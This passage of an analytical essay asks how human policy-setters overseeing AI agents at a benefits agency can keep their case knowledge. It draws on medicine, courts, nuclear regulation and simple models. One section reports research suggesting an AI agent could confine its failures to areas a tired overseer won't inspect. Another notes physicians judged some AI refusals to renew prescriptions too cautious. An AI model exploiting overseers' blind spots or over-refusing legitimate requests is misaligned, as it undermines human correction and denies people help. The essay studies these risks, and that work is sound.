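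In every stage the physician reviews a prescription the AI has already written, so the two do not decide in parallel, and anchoring probably accounts for some of the agreement. Having physicians choose a treatment from the patient's photographs and answers alone would be a harder test and would also give them practice at prescribing.

Shrinking the review is reasonable for low-risk acne treatment. But the first two stages cover at most about 600 patients, so a kind of patient who appears once in 2,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of being among them. The review would usually shrink before anyone had seen such a patient.

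An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, gives an idea of what such reviews find. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the system recommended. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed that request and usually thought it unnecessary. Agreement was 97 per cent when approval by either physician was counted.

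That second look could only raise the figure, because nobody re-examined the 91 per cent, some of which a more sceptical colleague might have questioned. The hardship agency would make the same mistake if its policy-setters discussed only disagreements, so they should also discuss a few claims on which everyone agreed.

The reviews led to changes. Physicians thought 31 per cent of the system's refusals to renew were too cautious, and Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more. The company also rated the risk to the patient in cases where the system and the physicians disagreed, and the ratings ran from none to "minor-to-moderate" according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The hardship agency could sort disagreements by how much harm a wrong answer would do, to help it decide which to discuss at length.

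### Decisions without consequences

A policy-setter who refuses a sample claim may take less care than a caseworker who knew that someone might lose a flat, because she knows the AI agent has already decided the claim. Dong Yan excluded 22 of the 240 trainees (9 per cent) from the main analysis, 12 for failing an attention check and ten for rushing, even though the task had only 12 cases rather than 500.

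Having nothing at stake may also help. Schauer thought that a judge's duty to do right by the people in front of her leads her to write a worse rule. A policy-setter who decides sample claims doesn't have that duty, so she can ask what would happen to everyone like the claimant. But if she is careless about the claim, she'll learn less from it.

The agency could give the sample some weight by letting it change real decisions. If the five conclude that the AI agent wrongly refused someone, the agency would pay that person. In breast screening, the second reader's decision counts as much as the first's, which may be part of why the readers keep their standards up. The agency would also need a policy on claims it should not have paid, and most people would find it unfair to demand money back from a claimant only because the lottery had picked their case.

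### When nobody learns the right answer

When a policy-setter and the AI decide a case differently, the comparison shows that one of them is mistaken, but not which one. Discussion may settle it when the question is what the policy requires. It is less reliable when the question is whether a claimant was telling the truth, because a group of people who never found out what became of earlier claimants can talk each other into great confidence in the wrong answer.

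Even in breast screening, where biopsies can confirm cancer, it is hard to tell how many cancers the readers missed. Cooper and colleagues had to estimate the number by counting the women whom nobody recalled and who developed cancer within three years. On that measure, the centres caught about 82 per cent of cancers, whether or not the second reader knew the first reader's decision.

The agency could do something similar on a small scale. About 1,000 of its 2,500 sample claims will be refusals, and a caseworker could telephone those people three months later to ask how they had managed and whether they had found the money elsewhere. Some won't answer, and some will have reason not to be fully truthful. But the policy-setters would learn what happened to people who otherwise drop out of the records, while they still remembered the decisions.

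### Tiredness and budgets

Most of the claims in a random sample are routine, and a policy-setter who has agreed with the AI agent 60 times in a row will probably read the next file less closely. Two or three claims a day are easier to do well than a month of deciding claims full-time, though a month would give her a better sense of the claims coming in. Working to a deadline would be worse if people assessing claims behave like those in the pathology study. Mixing a few old claims into each batch would show whether her criteria had drifted.

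Deciding the sample costs little compared with what the agency saved. The 2,500 claims take half of one caseworker's year, plus time for discussion, and the agency used to employ forty caseworkers. But the saving from stopping is easier to put in a budget than the loss. The argument for stopping also gets stronger as the results look better, because a year of 99 per cent agreement seems to prove that nobody needs to check.

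Utah's pilot follows that logic by making high agreement one of the conditions for less review. This makes sense if the review is meant to protect patients from the AI's mistakes, but agreement doesn't affect how much review policy-setters need to stay in practice. The English breast screening programme requires each reader to examine 5,000 mammograms a year, however accurate the reader is, and the agency could similarly set a fixed number of parallel decisions for its policy-setters.

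## Does sending policy-setters back to casework work?

A policy-setter making parallel decisions sees only what is in the file. If the hardship agency's form asks how much money a claimant has but not who can withdraw it, she could read hundreds of refusals without learning that a former partner controls one of a claimant's accounts. A caseworker can phone the claimant and ask who has access to the money. Rotation, which returns policy-setters to ordinary casework for set periods, would give them that contact, and their decisions would affect claimants.

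Courts have tried something like this for longer than any other institution.

### Supreme Court justices on the road

From 1789 to 1911, apart from a short break, US Supreme Court justices could also serve as trial judges. The Federal Judicial Center's *A Brief History of Circuit Riding* explains that Congress created circuit courts as the main federal trial courts but at first gave them no judges of their own. Instead, two justices travelled around each circuit and heard cases with the local district judge, a practice called riding circuit.

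Much of the justices' circuit work was routine. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Justices' Opinions on the U.S. Circuit Courts* mentions contract and property disputes, shipping cases, patent suits and ordinary federal crimes. But the justices also met constitutional questions that the Supreme Court had not yet decided. The Supreme Court had little business in its early years, and the scholar David Lynch argues that federal law therefore grew from the lower courts upwards. The justices who later settled the rules had often met the problems first as trial judges, which is close to what Holmes recommended.

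Congress had several reasons for making the justices ride circuit, and only some concerned what they would learn. It saved the cost of more judges. It also let the justices represent a new and distant government, and they used their speeches to grand juries to explain the law and the principles of the republic. Legislators did worry about a court shut away in the capital whose members never met citizens from elsewhere. Vladeck (2025), in *Bonus 171*, quotes an 1826 argument by James Buchanan, then a congressman, that was more about independence than case knowledge. Buchanan argued that the court would become political only if its judges settled in Washington, far from the people and close to the president's patronage.

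The justices also usually rode the circuit where they lived, partly because they would already know the law of their own and neighbouring states. To that extent, they brought local knowledge to the work instead of gaining it there.

Riding circuit was dangerous and uncomfortable for Supreme Court justices. In 1792 James Iredell's horse bolted, his carriage hit a tree, and a wheel ran over his leg. Samuel Chase fell through the ice while crossing the Susquehanna River on foot in 1800 and nearly drowned. Before the transcontinental railway opened in 1869, Stephen Field had to reach his western circuit by steamship and a train across Panama. The justices paid for their own lodgings, and William Cushing once shared a room with twelve other men.

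Supreme Court justices complained for a century about having to sit on circuit courts. Congress cut the number of justices on each circuit court from two to one in 1793, and created separate circuit judgeships in 1869. An 1891 law created new appeals courts and made the justices' attendance at the circuit courts optional, and most of them stopped attending. Congress abolished the circuit courts in 1911.

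It is very hard to tell whether riding circuit improved the rules the justices made. For most of the period they all did it, so there is no comparison group, and the 1891 law that let them stop also changed which cases reached the Supreme Court. The history is better evidence about whether such a scheme can last. The justices found the work a burden and kept asking to be excused, and over time Congress excused them. An agency's policy-setters will have their own reasons to ask, such as a consultation to finish or a minister to brief in the month when they are supposed to be deciding claims.

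The justices also objected that they might hear an appeal against a decision they had made as trial judges. Similarly, a policy-setter who refused a claimant in March might find it awkward to decide in June that the rule she applied was wrong. The agency could have one of the other four review the claims she had decided.

### New Jersey's former trial judges

New Jersey also used to give appellate judges trial duties, a practice it took from England. The people who drafted its 1947 constitution saw problems in one judge doing both jobs, but they wanted to keep the benefit of trial experience. They ended the double role and created an appeals court whose members had all been trial judges. Only two other American states have such a court.

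Fasciale (2024), in *Invaluable Knowledge*, defends this arrangement. He has been a trial lawyer, a trial judge and an appellate judge, and now sits on New Jersey's highest court. He draws on his own career of more than 35 years and conversations with about 20 appellate colleagues. He gives no figures comparing New Jersey's decisions with those of states that recruit differently, and his colleagues, who all reached the bench by the same route, had some reason to value it.

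His account is still useful because he says what judges learn from the experience, much of which concerns the trial judge's position. A trial judge may have 75 small claims to finish before lunch and 100 landlord and tenant cases in the afternoon. If she refuses on such a day to postpone a case already listed four times, an appellate judge who has done the job will understand why. Fasciale also thinks that former trial judges are better at telling which mistakes affected the outcome, and that they write more considerately about the judges they overrule. He accepts that they may go too easy on a colleague's mistake, or be tempted to substitute the decision they would have made.

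This part of the benefit would be smaller at the hardship agency, because AI agents don't get tired and a policy-setter doesn't need to make allowances for them. Knowledge of claimants could still help her. Fasciale describes ending a parent's rights over a child although the parent had tried to mend the relationship, and argues that the written record of an appeal can't replace such experience.

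He also says that trial experience counts for less the longer a judge has been away from it. He therefore wants appellate judges to return to the trial courts occasionally, at least to watch and if possible to try a case or handle a busy small-claims list. This would restore a little of the practice New Jersey ended in 1947.

### Did the judges learn, or make friends?

Two studies have examined whether judges' reversal rates change when they spend time in a different court. The reversal rate is the share of a judge's appealed decisions that a higher court overturns.

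American patent cases often depend on what the words of a patent cover, a question lawyers call claim construction. A trial judge decides this, and an appeals court, the Federal Circuit, reviews the decision. Trial judges sometimes sit on that court as visitors. Lemley and Miller (2014), in *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em*, found that after a judge had sat on one of its claim construction appeals, the court reversed that judge's own claim constructions half as often. According to Written Description's *Lemley & Miller* (2014), a blog post about the paper, the Federal Circuit found a mistake in 15.7 per cent of cases from judges who had already sat on such an appeal and in 33.1 per cent of cases from judges who had never visited.

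Before their visits, the Federal Circuit had reversed the visitors slightly more often than other judges, so they did not start out as better judges. Neither their years on the bench nor the number of patent cases they had handled fully explained the fall in their reversal rate. This looks like good evidence that people learn something from a short spell in another job.

Lemley and Miller conclude that it probably doesn't. The reversal rate also seemed to fall for the few visitors who heard no claim construction appeals there and so had little chance to learn how the court handled them. Lemley and Miller think the appeals judges had come to know and trust the visitors.

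Taiwan provides a better test because it promotes trial judges to its appeals courts for a limited term and then returns them to the trial courts. *Learning or Networking* (Lin and Chang, 2025) draws on data from nearly a million cases and focuses on 2,591 appeals. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

Comparing appeals judges who have worked with a returning judge to those who haven't can help separate the effects of friendship and learning. Suppose appeals judges overturned 30 per cent of her decisions before her promotion. After her return, they overturn 18 per cent when the case goes to someone she worked with and 26 per cent when it goes to a stranger. If the court assigns appeals without regard to who knows whom, the eight-point gap comes from acquaintance. The four-point fall among strangers could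 reflect learning, but she has also had more years on the bench, and the law may have become clearer.

The actual results have the same pattern. Reversals fell significantly when an appeal went to a former colleague of the judge who had written the decision. Reversal rates were also lower overall after the temporary promotions, which is consistent with learning, but Lin and Chang say this comparison can't establish the cause. Judges in Taiwan may well have learned something, but the evidence that acquaintance mattered is stronger.

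Both studies show how easily an agency could misjudge whether rotation works. If colleagues object less often to policy-setters' drafts after they return from casework, the drafts may be better, or the colleagues may be giving more weight to someone who has recently decided cases. A fairer test would be to have people who don't know who wrote a draft try it on recent claims.

The judges in these studies also moved in the opposite direction from rotation. A trial judge who visits an appeals court sees how her reviewers think, as a caseworker would by spending a month with the policy team. Rotation would instead send the policy team to do casework. American appeals judges may sit in trial courts but seldom do, and neither study measures how doing so affects their rulings.

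Getting to know caseworkers could be useful in itself. A policy-setter who has spent a month among them knows whom to call about joint accounts, and they may feel freer to tell her that a rule is absurd. But she can't get this benefit if AI agents decide every claim and there are no caseworkers.

### How much casework is enough?

The best figures on part-time practice come from American hospitals, where many doctors also spend time on research, management or family. Kato, Jena and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Physician Part-time Clinical Work and Patient Outcomes*, studied hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital care. According to HealthDay's *Patient mortality lower for hospitalists working more days* (2021), the data covered 19,170 doctors and 392,797 emergency admissions of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people.

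The researchers sorted the doctors into four equal groups by how many days a year they treated patients. Clay Smith, who summarised the paper for the website JournalFeed, gives the share of patients who died within 30 days:

| Doctors' clinical days per year | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Fewest | 10.5% |
| Second group | 10.0% |
| Third group | 9.5% |
| Most | 9.6% |

The gap between the top and bottom groups is about one extra death for every 110 patients. If lack of practice causes the gap, working well under full time is enough to avoid it, since the third group did as well as the fourth. A policy-setter might then keep her judgement reasonably sound without a full caseload.

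But nobody assigned the doctors to work fewer days, and some may have cut their hours because they were ill or exhausted. Hospitals that rely on part-time doctors may also be worse in other ways. A doctor who works only a few days may hand patients over to colleagues more often, which could do harm however skilled she is. Using emergency admissions helps a little, because people who arrive by ambulance don't usually choose their doctor. Most earlier studies, as MDedge reports, looked at patients outside hospital, where deaths are rare and the doctor's effect is harder to separate from other differences.

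*Study Based on US Medical Big Data Finds Higher Mortality Rates* (2021), a press release from Hirotaka Kato's university, Keio, suggests that part-time work may raise mortality and that part-time doctors may need extra support. The first claim is about as strong as a single comparison of this kind can support. Even the doctors who worked the fewest days were still treating patients, so the study can't show how someone would perform after years without treating any. The study also measures how well people handle cases, which for a policy-setter is only a means to writing better rules.

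Policy-setters who rotate back into casework for a few weeks a year would be the least practised caseworkers in the agency. If practice matters as much as supporters of rotation believe, the people whose claims they handle will get worse decisions.

Bainbridge suggested a much shorter form of practice for plant operators, who would control the process by hand for a brief period in every shift. If managers found this laughable, she thought, they would have to provide practice on a simulator. She also pointed out that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody knows about. At the old caseworkers' pace, a claim takes a little over twenty minutes, so the equivalent for a policy-setter might be one claim before lunch each day. This is easier to protect than a month away from the office, and daily practice would probably slow the decline in the policy-setter's judgement. It would be a poor way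 to learn about claimants, because they often don't answer the telephone until the next day.

Some companies send head-office managers to serve customers or make deliveries for a few days a year. These schemes seem to have produced many anecdotes but no published measurement of whether the managers made better policy afterwards. At the agency, a policy-setter who did a week of casework would handle about 100 claims and have a 5 per cent chance of seeing a blocked account. She would probably understand better how the form confuses people, and perhaps remember one claimant in particular. Schauer's warning applies more to her than to a full-time caseworker, because she has so few other claims to compare with that one.

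Fasciale thinks two to five years as a trial judge is ideal before someone moves to an appeals court, but he says the kind of experience matters more than its length. A judge with a busy list can see thousands of cases in under six months. A new policy-setter at the hardship agency could decide about 2,500 claims in that time. It therefore seems sensible for her to do one long spell of casework before she writes any rules, then shorter ones to keep her experience current.

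She should also decide some claims under rules she didn't draft. She knows what she meant by "savings" in her own rules, so she will fill any gap in the wording from memory without noticing it. When she applies a colleague's rule, she has to work from the text, as the AI agents do.

### Legal duties to keep the know-how

Some regulators already require organisations to understand work they no longer do. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, expects a site's operator to be an "intelligent customer" of its contractors. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), defines this as being able to see when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and judge the result. According to the guide, decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents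 and near misses in dangerous industries, including the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion.

Inspectors check that the operator has identified the posts that carry this role and that the people in them are demonstrably competent. They also ask what would happen if one of those people left, and whether only one person holds the knowledge. An operator that wants to contract out a major part of its technical work must assess how its own ability might degrade over time and share that assessment with the regulator.

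If a contractor writes the safety case, the document that argues a plant is safe, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires the operator to understand it well enough to question it and to lead the presentation of its arguments to ONR. The operator does not need to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself. ONR leaves operators to decide how much practice they need to gain that understanding.

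An outside inspector could run a similar test on the hardship agency by picking 20 refusals at random and asking the policy-setters to defend each one without seeing the AI agent's reasons. The policy-setters could fail even if every refusal followed the policy.

The nuclear arrangement also depends on a supply of outside experts, which the agency may lack. Contractors' staff still do the work, so an operator can recruit some of them if its own experts leave. ONR tells inspectors to consider whether the necessary knowledge is scarce or easy to find in the market. If every benefits agency hands its claims to AI agents, knowledge of casework will become scarce everywhere at about the same time. *Intelligent customer capability*, from HSE, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, links the principle to "corporate memory" and so to staff turnover and succession. The agency is weakest there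 because it has nobody to succeed its five policy-setters.

The European Union's AI Act requires less. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. Another article, also published by the Commission, requires the system's supplier to enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much.

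Neither article specifies how overseers are to stay competent, so a policy-setter who decided her last claim ten years ago and has taken a course on the software might well qualify. English breast screening has a much more definite rule, which requires readers to read a minimum number of cases.

The duties are also not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency in the EU that installed its AI agents this year could therefore spend more than three years without these duties,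 which is long enough for its former caseworkers to lose their familiarity with the claims.

The same regulation also softened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding. Even the original duty would not have required anyone to know about claims.

### Keeping back some of the caseload

Once AI agents decide every claim, policy-setters can rotate back to casework only if the agency holds some claims back for them. Those claims are then decided by a person who may be worse at applying the policy. Suppose, as before, that AI agents misapply the policy in 1 per cent of claims and policy-setters in 5 per cent, and that policy-setters decide 5,000 claims a year, as the old caseworkers did.

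| Casework each year, per policy-setter | Claims the five decide | Chance that at least one meets a blocked account | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 500 | 22% | 20 |
| One month | 2,100 | 65% | 84 |
| Three months | 6,250 | 96% | 250 |

Parallel decisions on 2,500 claims have a 71 per cent chance of including a blocked account, compared with 65 per cent for a month of rotation. They take little more time and expose no claimant to a policy-setter's mistakes, so rotation is a worse way to draw rare claims. But policy-setters on rotation can telephone, which makes them more likely to recognise a rare claim when they get one. If those reading files notice only half the blocked accounts they see, their group's chance of noticing at least one falls to 46 per cent, while the group on rotation keeps most of its 65 per cent.

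The agency can remove most of the risk to claimants by having a colleague settle any disagreement between the policy-setter and the AI agent before anyone writes to the claimant. The policy-setter decides each claim first, and the software then shows what the AI agent would have decided. Of the 2,100 claims in a month's rotation, the two would differ on about 124. If the colleague chooses correctly nine times out of ten, about 13 claims end in a wrong decision, including the one or so that both got wrong, compared with 21 if the AI agents decided alone. Claimants are better off this way as long as the colleague is right at least five times in six and the mistakes of people and AI agents are unrelated.

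That second condition may not hold, because both could misread the same confusing letter. These figures cover only mistakes in applying the policy, so the policy-setter also needs permission to pay a blocked account as an exception and a way to report why she did.

Delay is harder to avoid. An AI agent can answer within minutes, while a person may take days, and someone facing eviction on Friday can't wait for a colleague to settle a disagreement. The agency could immediately pay the claims the AI agent approves and still have the policy-setter decide every claim in her batch without knowing which ones it had paid. But if she phoned a claimant who had been paid, she would find out. The agency can't both pay a claim immediately and let her talk to the claimant before she decides without knowing the outcome, so she should probably keep those conversations for less urgent claims.

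Drawing lots for who gets the slower and less practised decision-maker may seem unfair. Medicine accepts something similar when trainee doctors treat real patients under supervision, because future patients will need experienced doctors. The justification depends on the supervision and on the agency using what its policy-setters learn. If rotation leads to an exception for blocked accounts, 100 people a year get help they would otherwise have missed. But the claimants in the policy-setters' batch will have taken a risk without helping later claimants if the policy-setters come back refreshed and leave the savings limit as it was.

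Rotating the five current policy-setters through casework also does nothing to produce their successors. For that, the agency would need a small permanent casework team. Four full-time caseworkers would decide 20,000 claims a year, a tenth of the total, and some could eventually move into policy work. Without checks, they would make about 800 more mistakes a year than AI agents would. With the same check as before, somebody would have to settle about 1,180 disagreements a year, or about five every working day, which is good training for a policy-setter.

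A permanent team would also give the policy-setters colleagues to work beside during their own spells of casework, whom they could call during the rest of the year. The agency would have new human decisions to compare with those of its AI agents. It would pay four salaries instead of the former forty, and someone would have to spend time settling the disagreements. Circuit riding suggests that the greater difficulty would be keeping the team after the people who remember why it exists have retired.

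## Does policy-level direction erode itself?

If the hardship agency never sets up a casework team, its policy-setters will know less about the claims each year. Self-erosion means something stronger, that a way of directing work uses up the knowledge it needs and nothing restores it. On this view, the five former caseworkers rely on what they learned in their old jobs, and policy-level direction works only until that knowledge runs out.

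### Overseers who get worse at overseeing

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the clearest recent case for something like this erosion in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because overseeing an AI agent well takes critical judgement and a good knowledge of the work, and long use of automated systems weakens both.

They mostly have in mind someone who approves an agent's steps as it works. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After a while alarm fatigue sets in, and the person mistakes a fluent plan for a good one. She also works out less for herself, so, like Bainbridge's plant operators, she is poorly prepared to step in when something rare goes wrong.

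The loss may then affect the agent too, even if nobody at the company intends it. Companies train AI systems partly on signals from users, such as whether they approved an action. A tired overseer approves weak plans that an alert one would reject. If the company counts approvals as successes, training will favour whatever people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next decision harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas.

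The training loop would make the decline self-reinforcing, but it is the least tested part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility, supported mainly by research that found users prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily.

The thesis also fits people who approve actions better than it fits policy-setters. A policy-setter at the agency has difficulty because she never sees a claim, not because she tires of approving them. She would forget just as much if she had retired, so overseeing isn't what makes her forget. The training loop could still affect her if the agents' supplier retrains them every year and treats decisions that the five didn't question as good ones. As the five forget, they would question fewer decisions, and the supplier would mistake their silence for satisfaction.

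Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They say a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan of many steps while it runs. They also cite users who say they struggle to stay attentive, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. This evidence can't show whether people adapt over several years, so the difference between searching and supervising is the stronger argument.

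Explanations help only overseers who can still judge them, and no interface will stop a manager from giving one person too many hours of approvals. Better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, are therefore not enough on their own, although Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that they are.

The last view is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has yet shown this, and that the law requires oversight now. Alignment training also often relies on people's ratings, so it would suffer if the raters' judgement weakened.

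Their conclusion is conditional, because they blame current ways of building and using agents and recommend remedies that include regular work without AI. Some of these remedies, such as enforced breaks and deliberately planted errors, don't rely on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they should still work after that judgement has declined.

### A model of the loss

A small model can separate ordinary decline from self-erosion. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

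Let K be the share of current kinds of claim that a policy-setter understands. Each year she loses a share d of what she knows, partly by forgetting and partly because new kinds of claim replace the ones she knew. She also learns a share s of what she doesn't know:

next year's K = (1 − d) × K + s × (1 − K)

K stops changing when she learns as much as she loses, so that s × (1 − K) = d × K. Solving for K gives:

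K = s ÷ (s + d)

Suppose d is 0.2, which is about right if one kind of claim in twenty is new each year and someone forgets 16 per cent of the rest. K would then settle at 0.8 for a full-time caseworker who learned 80 per cent of what she didn't know each year, and at 0.33 for a policy-setter who read a few files and learned 10 per cent. If the policy-setter learned nothing, K would fall from 0.8 to about 0.26 in five years and keep falling.

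At 0.33 she understands only a third of the kinds of claim, which is a serious loss, but her understanding falls no further. The agency can also restore some of it by paying for more learning. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 would bring her back to 0.5.

The picture changes if what she learns depends on what she already knows. To search the log for blocked accounts, she has to suspect that they exist. The Finnish accountants had this trouble when they couldn't tell their managers everything the old software did. To represent it, let s equal a × K, where a measures how well she turns existing knowledge into new knowledge:

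next year's K = (1 − d) × K + a × K × (1 − K)

She now learns as much as she loses when a × (1 − K) = d, so K settles at 1 − d ÷ a, which is 0.6 if a is 0.5 and d is 0.2. If a is no greater than d, she always loses more than she learns, and K falls to zero.

Only that last case, where learning depends on knowledge, is self-erosion in the strict sense, because the loss itself reduces learning. If the agency gave her the log ten years later, she would hardly know what to look for. K also falls to zero when s is zero, but only because the agency has stopped all learning, which it could restart at any time.

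| How the policy-setter learns (K starts at 0.8, d = 0.2) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full caseload, s = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A few files, s = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Nothing, s = 0 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Learning depends on knowledge, a = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
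| Learning depends on knowledge, a = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0 |

After three years, the knowledge of a policy-setter who reads a few files is at 0.49, and that of one whose learning depends weakly on her knowledge is at 0.46. Only one of these declines will level off, but no test of five people could tell them apart. An agency that measured its policy-setters' knowledge for three years would learn that it was falling, but not whether it would level off.

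A small amount of learning that doesn't depend on existing knowledge is enough to keep K from falling to zero. If s is 0.1 + 0.1 × K, for example, K settles at 0.41. Parallel decisions on a random sample supply this kind of learning, because a lottery picks the claims and nobody has to know what to look for. Rotation does too, since claimants phone about whatever has gone wrong. In both cases the policy-setter still has to recognise a blocked account when she meets one, so her learning always depends partly on what she knows.

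Self-erosion in the strict sense therefore requires every source of learning to depend on existing knowledge. Few real agencies would meet that condition, since most get some angry letters, which arrive however little the policy-setters know. Their knowledge could still settle at a level too low for writing good rules. Nobody has measured a, d or s for any group of policy-setters. The model also counts all kinds of claim equally, so someone at 0.41 might know the common kinds well and miss only the rare ones, or the reverse.

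### Better agents, less reason to learn

The model takes the amount of learning as given, but an organisation chooses that amount, and good AI agents give it a reason to choose less. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) analyses this choice for an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Staff skill in the paper behaves much like K, in that next period's skill is what remains of current skill plus what new practice and training add.

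When the checker improves, an extra hour of training prevents fewer errors, because the checker would have caught most of them anyway. The organisation therefore pays for less training. In a numerical example, an organisation with a fairly weak checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75 per cent at the moment it fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 per cent. Rebuilding starts at once, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations has shrunk to six percentage points.

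The organisation in this example foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error, so neither complacency nor selfishness explains the result. It is also better off on average, missing 8.8 per cent of errors over a long run of good and bad periods, compared with 15 per cent for the organisation with the weaker checker. But its staff do much worse during breakdowns.

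An organisation that bears only part of the harm trains people still less. With a checker of middling quality, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, while one that bears all of it detects 50 per cent. The hardship agency resembles the first, because when it refuses a woman who can't reach her savings, she suffers most of the harm and the agency suffers very little.

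These figures are simulated. Gan and Gan note that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation is consistent with their account but doesn't isolate the mechanism. They propose that the organisation set a minimum level of unaided skill instead of letting costs determine it. In the example, requiring staff to detect at least half of all errors without the checker raises costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the best checker and adds nothing for the others.

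American rules for nuclear plants already require a minimum amount of practice. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The requirement does not depend on how good the plant's automation is.

### Who decides when the policy-setter doesn't know?

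Economists had noticed much earlier that power within an organisation shifts away from people who lack information. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

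In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects. Each can learn what the projects would yield, but this takes effort. At least one project would be a disaster, so a boss who has learned nothing won't pick one herself. If the subordinate has investigated and recommends a project, she accepts it, because their interests overlap enough that his favourite is unlikely to be bad for her. She could overrule him but has no reason to, so he has real authority without any formal authority.

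How hard the boss investigates depends on what she would gain. If the best project is worth B to her, the subordinate finds his favourite with probability e, and that favourite gives her a share α of B on average, then her gain from knowing the answer herself is:

(1 − α × e) × B

Suppose an AI agent at the hardship agency always recommends a change to the policy. The best available change is worth 100 to the policy-setters, and the agent's recommendations are worth 90 to them on average. Working out the best change themselves would gain them 10, so they will do it if the time it takes is worth 5 to them. If a better agent's recommendations are worth 99, they would gain only 1, so they approve what it recommends.

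They are right to do so on these numbers, since 99 is more than the 95 they had before. But although they keep the right to set the savings limit, they no longer decide what the rule is. The agent now decides that, and so, indirectly, does whoever trained it.

The boss in the model also knows how far she can trust the subordinate, because α is fixed and she takes it into account. The policy-setters have to estimate it, which takes some of the case knowledge that they can lose by deferring. Without that knowledge, they might believe that the agent's recommendations are worth 99 when they are worth 60, and would have nothing to check the belief against.

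Aghion and Tirole give bosses a good reason to leave subordinates alone, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they don't expect to be overruled. An AI agent presumably doesn't need that encouragement. An agency that delegates to AI agents and lets its policy-setters stay ignorant of individual cases therefore loses control, as usually happens with delegation, and misses one of delegation's main benefits.

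They also mention that thesis jury members who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it. The same would happen to policy-setters who first thought about joint accounts when a 200-page revision arrived the week before it took effect.

### Tracking and tracing

People who have lost real authority might still control the outcome in some weaker sense. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what that sense could be. They focus on weapons that select targets by themselves, but they extend the account to self-driving cars and hope to cover other systems. They don't think a person must always approve each action, which leaves room for policy-level direction. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

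Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. Those reasons may be a legislator's or policy-maker's rather than the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Their example is a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

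The same test applies to the savings limit, which is meant to reserve benefits for people with no other means. The AI agent refuses a woman with too much money in a joint account even if her former partner has blocked her from withdrawing it. Because its decision doesn't depend on whether she can use the money, the agent follows the rule but fails to track the reason for it.

A policy-setter with little case knowledge might still meet the tracking condition. An AI agent that understood the purpose of the limit could pay the woman even if nobody at the agency had ever thought of blocked accounts. The policy-setter's reasons would then guide decisions in cases she couldn't have imagined. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that the system's responsiveness be demonstrable and verifiable. Somebody had to think of showing the wolf program a husky in the snow to discover its flaw.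 Verifying an agent similarly requires somebody to think of claims where the rule and its purpose call for different decisions, and that takes case knowledge.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but think that using it properly is the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. No single person meets both requirements, so there is a gap in responsibility.

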